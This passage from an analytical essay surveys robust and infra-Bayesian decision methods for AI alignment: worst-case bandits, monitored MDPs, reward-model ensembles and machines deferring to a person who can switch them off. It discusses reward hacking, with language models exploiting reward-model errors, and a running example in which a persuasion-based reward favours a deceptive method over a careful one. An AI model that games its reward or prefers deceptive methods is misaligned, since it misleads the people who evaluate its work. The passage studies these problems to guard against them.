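These Bayesian agents are easy to beat. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior over the permitted probabilities would also choose the second arm, since it would expect 0.6 from that arm and 0.5 from the first. It would therefore get the same guarantee of 0.4. Here the set adds only a reason for the choice that does not depend on a prior. If the first arm's range were 0.3 to 0.9 and the second's 0.4 to 0.5, the agent with the uniform prior would choose the first arm, while an agent using the worst-case rule would still choose the second. The second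 arm would be safer against an opponent who controlled the probabilities, but someone who merely did not know them might give up a lot by choosing it.

In another test, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. Some worlds are safe, but in risky ones the arm that gives rewards more often also occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior about which arm gives rewards more often, but plans for the worst case about whether the world is risky.

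| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The set protected the agent from a very bad prior, but a Bayesian with a good prior did just as well in the risky worlds. In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's. The experiment did not include a Bayesian with a moderate prior. The reported regrets suggest that each use of the trapped arm added about 9.6 to regret on average, while avoiding the same arm in a safe world added 0.4. A Bayesian who knew which arm gave rewards more often would avoid that arm whenever its credence in a risky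 world was above 0.04. Even a roughly chosen precise credence of 0.1 would probably have made the agent about as cautious as the set did.

### The cost of learning and computation

Aryal and colleagues' agent handles only small problems. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, ask when this kind of learning is practical on a larger scale. In a robust bandit, each hypothesis assigns every arm a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions over outcomes. One hypothesis is true, but in each round an adversary can pick any distribution that hypothesis allows. The learner sees the outcome and tries to do as well as someone who knew the true hypothesis and chose the arm with the best guaranteed payoff.

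For one class of problems with linear constraints, Kosoy and Pathak give a learner whose total regret over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to √T. With a hundred times as many rounds, total regret grows about tenfold, so regret per round falls to about a tenth. No learner can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The learner estimates which outcomes are possible and chooses the arm with the best worst-case score, treating outcomes that conflict with the estimate as less of a threat. It revises the estimate when the average outcome departs too far from it. The learner runs in polynomial time, so the computation remains manageable as the problem grows.

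Small changes to the problem remove that advantage. In the tractable version, the possible outcomes form a ball. If they instead form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions), even finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time. Kosoy and Pathak also describe a case in which planning is easy but learning is still hard.

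An agent can have low regret in a robust bandit and still earn low rewards. In Aryal and colleagues' first test, an agent that earned 0.4 per round would have no regret by this standard, even if the other arm had been yielding 0.7. The learner also needs to see each outcome and know its reward. A researcher sees the grader's approvals but knows no formula for calculating soundness from them.

### Rewards that the agent never sees

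In a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the agent normally sees every reward. In a monitored Markov decision process, a monitor such as a human supervisor or a sensor may hide some rewards, but the agent still earns them. Parisi and colleagues give an example in which the best policy is to collect a reward without turning the monitor on.

How hard it is to find the best policy depends on which reward functions the agent cannot tell apart. The problem is solvable if one policy is best under all of them. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls the problem hopeless if every policy is best under at least one of them, as happens when the agent never observes any rewards.

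*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a policy for problems where some rewards stay hidden. After enough failed attempts to observe a reward, the agent assumes the reward has the lowest possible value and plans accordingly. In the paper's illustration, going right leads to a snake, going up leads to gold, and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The agent can never see what happens on the left, so it settles for the gold.

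Too much pessimism would stop the agent from discovering rewards that are hard but not impossible to observe. The algorithm therefore reserves some episodes for trying to observe rewards it has not yet seen. Kazemipour and colleagues prove that the algorithm makes a limited number of poor decisions by this worst-case standard, although the limit rises as observable rewards become harder to see. It beat the best earlier algorithm on 43 of 48 benchmarks and roughly matched it on the other five.

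In a separate test, the agent crossed a grid in which the rewards on some squares were permanently hidden. The new algorithm learned to avoid those squares, whereas the older one kept visiting them. But the researchers had given the squares the lowest possible reward, −10, so assuming the worst was bound to be correct. The new algorithm would have avoided them even if their rewards had been high.

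The method also requires a truthful monitor, which shows either the true reward or nothing. A grader that approves an unsound report is not truthful. If the agent ignored the grader and treated soundness as permanently hidden, the problem would be hopeless, because every report would get the lowest possible value and the rule could not distinguish between policies that produced the same number of reports.

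### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models had already tried a simpler way of planning against several rewards. They train a reward model on human preferences to predict which outputs people will like, then train the language model to score well on it. Because the language model may learn to exploit the reward model's errors, some developers use an ensemble of reward models. An ensemble resembles a small credal set, and taking the lowest score in the ensemble is a version of the worst-case rule.

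Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each combination of three tasks and three model sizes. They pretrained five models from different random starting points, then trained each five times on the same task data. The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but disagreed much more about outputs that a language model had optimised to score well on one of them. On two of the tasks, two reward models with different pretraining picked different outputs as the best of 16 more than half the time.

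Ensembles of five reward models were more robust than single models, especially when the members had different pretraining. Taking the lowest score generally worked worse than using the mean, the median or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Models trained on comparisons can each add a different constant to their scores for a given prompt, so Eisenstein and colleagues had to change the training to make the lowest score meaningful.

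The ensembles did not eliminate the problem because their members made some of the same mistakes. Language models trained to write factual summaries made them too short, and those trained to write good summaries made them too long. Models trained to be helpful gave formulaic answers too often. These errors remained even when every ensemble member had different pretraining.

Later mathematical work explains why adding members has limited value. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members are unbiased, training on the ensemble approaches the best possible result at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of members. If they share a bias, the ensemble converges on that bias. For example, if every pair of members has errors with a correlation of 0.3, averaging five members reduces the error variance to 0.3 + 0.7/5, or 44%, of a single member's. Averaging an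 unlimited number would reduce it only to 30%.

Disagreement is also an unreliable warning of error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that it reveals the judges' individual errors but not any error they all share. Such an error can undermine methods that rely on disagreement. For example, the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives an action less weight when its estimates of the action's value disagree or when human ratings vary. It assumes that measured uncertainty limits how wrong the reward can be, which may be false when there is a shared error.

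An ensemble contains only the rewards that training happened to produce. The soundness and belief rewards may fit the data equally well, but if training nearly always produces a model of belief, every member of the ensemble will be one. Their agreement would show that training is consistent, but not that they learned the reward the developers wanted.

### Deferring to a person

An agent that is unsure what people want could also let them decide. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model a machine with a proposal that it can carry out, drop, or refer to a person, who then either allows it or switches the machine off. The machine's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, which it has to infer from their past choices.

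If the person never makes mistakes, deferring to them is always at least as good as the alternatives. If the person makes mistakes but the machine is certain what they want, the machine never defers, because it can make the same choice without the mistakes. When the machine is uncertain and the person is fallible, deferring is better only if the person's knowledge improves the outcome more than their mistakes worsen it. In 1,000 simulations, a machine that used a single best estimate of the person's values never deferred, while machines that represented their uncertainty sometimes did.

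People can also look more fallible than they are. Someone who cares about both speed and safety may be unable to compare the status quo with a proposal that is faster but less safe. If the machine requires a choice, they may give speed more weight on one day and safety on another, and their choices will look like random errors. A machine that was certain what the person wanted would then stop deferring. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want machines to let people say that they cannot compare two options. They prove that no other action is then definitely better than deferring, provided that the person makes no real mistakes. The result is weak because the alternatives may not be definitely worse either.

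In this model, the person's preferences are incomplete, but the machine can learn them with a precise prior. Benavoli and colleagues make this point in reply to the criticism that AI systems should learn with sets of probabilities. Their results support representing uncertainty about what people want, but do not show that the machine's own credences must be imprecise.

All this assumes that the person knows something useful. In the earlier example, the organisation's expected share of sound reports ranges from 0.75 to 0.875, and it gains 1 for releasing a sound report and loses 4 for releasing an unsound one. The value of referring each report to a person depends on what that person can recognise.

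| What the person does | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Judges every report correctly | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Approves 90% of sound reports and half of unsound ones | 0.175 | 0.538 |
| Approves half of all reports at random | −0.125 | 0.188 |
| Approves every report | −0.25 | 0.375 |

Deferring to even the fairly lenient reviewer in the second row is better than either releasing or withholding every report, whatever the expected share within the range. For any given share, deferring to the person who approves at random is halfway between releasing and withholding, so one of those is always at least as good. Deferring to the person who approves everything is the same as releasing every report. A reviewer who falls for the same polished reports as the grader could be almost as unhelpful, and without labels the organisation would not know which row it was in.

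People may know what they want even if they cannot check whether they are getting it. Evaluators can tell the machine to value soundness over persuasion, which could remove the belief reward from the set of possible rewards. They may also have other reasons to keep the power to switch the machine off. Neither the instruction nor the off switch helps them tell a sound report from a convincing one.

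### Sets that are too wide or too narrow

Critics of worst-case planning object that it can rule out every useful act. An agent that assumes the lowest value for unseen rewards will never release a report if it knows that withholding is worth 0. Minimising regret is sometimes less restrictive. If the expected share is between 0.75 and 0.875, releasing a report could fall short of the best choice by at most 0.25 and withholding it by as much as 0.375, so an organisation minimising regret would release it. But if the share could be anything from 0 to 0.889, releasing could fall short by as much as 4 and withholding by about 0.44, so the organisation would withhold everything, as it would under worst-case planning.

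A set that is too narrow can fail without warning. If every reward in the set is a version of the belief reward, then under all of them the deceptive method is worth 0.9 and the careful method 0.6, so the worst-case rule, maximality and regret all favour the deceptive method. The guarantees for Rob-ReL and for correlated proxies apply only if the true reward is in the set, and Kosoy and Pathak's learner needs a true hypothesis in its class. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can be vaguer than Bayesian ones, which makes it easier to include a true one, but vaguer hypotheses also give weaker guarantees.

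Adding the soundness reward would make the worst-case rule choose the careful method again. The ratings fit the belief reward just as well, so the developer would need a reason other than the ratings to treat soundness as a possible goal. But if the developer added every reward that fits the ratings, some might penalise the careful method in situations the ratings do not cover. If even one made that method worth less than doing nothing, an agent following the worst-case rule would do nothing.
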